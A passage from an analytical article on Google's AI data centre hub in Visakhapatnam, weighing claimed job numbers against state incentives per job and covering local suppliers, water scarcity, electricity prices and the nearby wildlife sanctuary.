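In their May paper, Bahar and Wright calculated about 2.3 other jobs for each direct job in a typical hyperscale county, but they have since revised the employment effects that even this figure was based on. Indian wages are lower, so the same spending supports more people, but hardly sixteen times as many.

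The budget provides another check on the figure of 188,000 jobs. According to Epoch AI's figures, roughly a third of a data centre's cost goes on buildings, land and utility works. Most of the rest goes on equipment that India would have to import. A third of $15 billion over five years is $1 billion a year, or about $5,300 per job. That is more than a construction worker in Andhra Pradesh usually earns in a year, so the number is not impossible, but the $1 billion also has to pay for steel, transformers, generators and the contractors' profits.

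A Brazilian estimate suggests a more realistic upper limit on jobs. FGV Projetos, the consulting arm of a Brazilian foundation, calculated that a 100 MW AI data centre would create about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the study, according to *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on the industry's effects in Brazil. Neither company had an obvious reason to want a low estimate. Multiplying by ten for a gigawatt gives 125,600 construction jobs and 18,600 permanent ones. This probably overstates the permanent jobs, because a site ten times as large does not need ten times as many guards and technicians.

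### What the state is paying

The state's investment board capped the incentives for the project at 22,002 crore rupees, or about $2.5 billion, according to The Week's *Andhra Pradesh and Google plan a phased data centre revolution* (2025). That is 1.1 million rupees for each of the 200,000 promised jobs, but the cost per job depends almost entirely on which estimate of the number of jobs is right.

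| Jobs | Who made the estimate | Incentives per job |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000, direct and indirect | Nara Lokesh, state minister | 11 lakh rupees ($12,600) |
| 188,000 a year, direct and indirect | The state, citing Google and Access Partnership | 11.7 lakh rupees ($13,400) |
| 18,600, permanent | FGV Projetos for two companies, multiplied by ten | 1.2 crore rupees ($135,000) |
| 1,000, permanent and on site | Upper limit of Google's "hundreds" | 22 crore rupees ($2.5 million) |

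The last row understates value because it ignores construction and suppliers. The first two rows overstate it by assuming that every forecast job will materialise and that none would exist without the subsidy.

The incentives include a 10% subsidy on plant and machinery, full exemption from stamp duty and registration charges, and discounted land. The state will also refund its share of the goods and services tax on construction, up to 2,245 crore rupees. The electricity discount is one rupee per kilowatt-hour, up to a total of 4,800 crore rupees. A constant load of one gigawatt would reach that limit after about five and a half years.

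If the hub would not have come without the incentives, the state loses no revenue from the tax breaks, because it would not otherwise have collected those taxes. But somebody has to cover the electricity discount every year.

The main question is therefore whether the incentives changed Google's decision. In American counties with hyperscale data centres, incentives were only about 2% of construction investment, and Brookings reports that power, land and fibre decide the location. In Andhra Pradesh, incentives are capped at about 25% of the 87,520 crore rupees of investment that the state approved. An offer that large could well have influenced Google's choice between Indian states. According to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google's Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar*, an official from neighbouring Karnataka said that Andhra Pradesh's subsidies were much higher and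 that Karnataka's policy waives neither land prices nor the state's goods and services tax.

If Google would otherwise have built the hub in another Indian state, the incentives only changed which state hosts it. Andhra Pradesh may still be better off, but India as a whole has paid for compute that it would have hosted anyway.

The published conditions also do little to encourage AI development. According to The Week, the electricity discount lasts ten years, and the hub gets another five if it reaches the proposed investment and capacity. Neither condition concerns jobs, research or local AI firms. The state could have made the last five years depend on, say, a research laboratory with 200 staff, which an inspector could check as easily as the number of megawatts.

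### Racks, batteries and warehouses

Google and the state are trying to bring some suppliers to the city. At the groundbreaking, Bikash Koley, who runs Google's global infrastructure, promised "local-first procurement". India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, urged Google to go further by making servers in India and developing plants for memory chips and for chip packaging and testing.

The plans of December 2026 would bring some related industry to the state. The rack-assembly plant will fit cooling and network equipment as well as accelerators, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). EcoBox will develop the logistics hub with Google, and other businesses in the state, such as car makers and online shops, will be able to use it. Google will also pay for battery storage and support courses in running solar and battery systems.

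Rack assembly is useful industrial work, and the plant could later serve other data centres in the region. Most American counties that host data centres have no such plant. But the most valuable parts will still come from abroad, and people who fit accelerators into racks do not learn to train models by doing so. Similarly, the solar and battery courses will give the region more skilled technicians but no more AI researchers. The plant is best seen as a gain for manufacturing, and the size of that gain depends on whether it keeps working after 2031, when Google expects to have filled the site and will need new racks mainly for replacements.

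### Water, power and land

Residents live with a data centre's drawbacks whether or not any AI development follows, and many object, mainly over water. Visakhapatnam gets 410 million litres a day and needs 480 million, so about 15% of demand goes unmet and rationing is common, according to *Google's $19 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the summer of 2026, activists and children marched through the city with banners that read "We cannot drink DATA".

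Some opponents have gone to court. The activist group Jal Biradari told the state's High Court that the hub would strain a nearby reservoir, and on 3 August the court asked the government to respond. The Human Rights Forum filed three petitions with India's environmental court, according to Financial Express' *'We cannot drink DATA'*. The forum argues that the authorities cleared the project without properly assessing the effect of taking water from a rural drinking-water scheme. The state denies that it will divert any water from homes, villages or the reservoir.

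Air cooling answers much of this objection, because evaporative cooling is usually a data centre's largest use of water. The hub will still need water for its staff and for construction. Google promises that by 2030 it will replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes, but The New Indian Express reports that this target covers all its operations, so it guarantees nothing for Visakhapatnam in particular. The state has also reportedly promised the hub a guaranteed supply for 20 years. The city rations water, so residents can reasonably ask why a company has a guarantee that they lack. If the hub needs little water, the state could publish a daily limit with little burden on Google.

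The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Yue and Zeng found retail prices rose by about 5% after a data centre opened, but only in the places where they could isolate the effect. Alvarez and colleagues found a rise of 0.9% for each unit of data-centre growth, but it disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. Neither result applies easily to Andhra Pradesh, where a regulator sets the tariffs. Google says it pays the full cost of the grid upgrades it needs, which would remove one of the usual reasons for higher bills. Demand from the hub could still raise power prices for the state's other customers if new power plants do not open in time.

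Objections to the use of land concern wildlife and housing costs. The Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, home to leopards and pangolins, is about 860 metres from the site. Petitioners fear that construction and noise will disturb the animals, while the state says the distance is greater than the law requires. Google promises measures to reduce the noise, which is a bigger concern at an air-cooled site because it has many large fans. If house prices rise as they did around American data centres, local owners will gain and tenants will pay higher rents.

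Activists want a moratorium on new data centres in Andhra Pradesh until there is better evidence of their effects, but construction has continued. When Reuters visited on 3 August, the day of the High Court's order, earthmovers had cut the hillside above the site into terraces.
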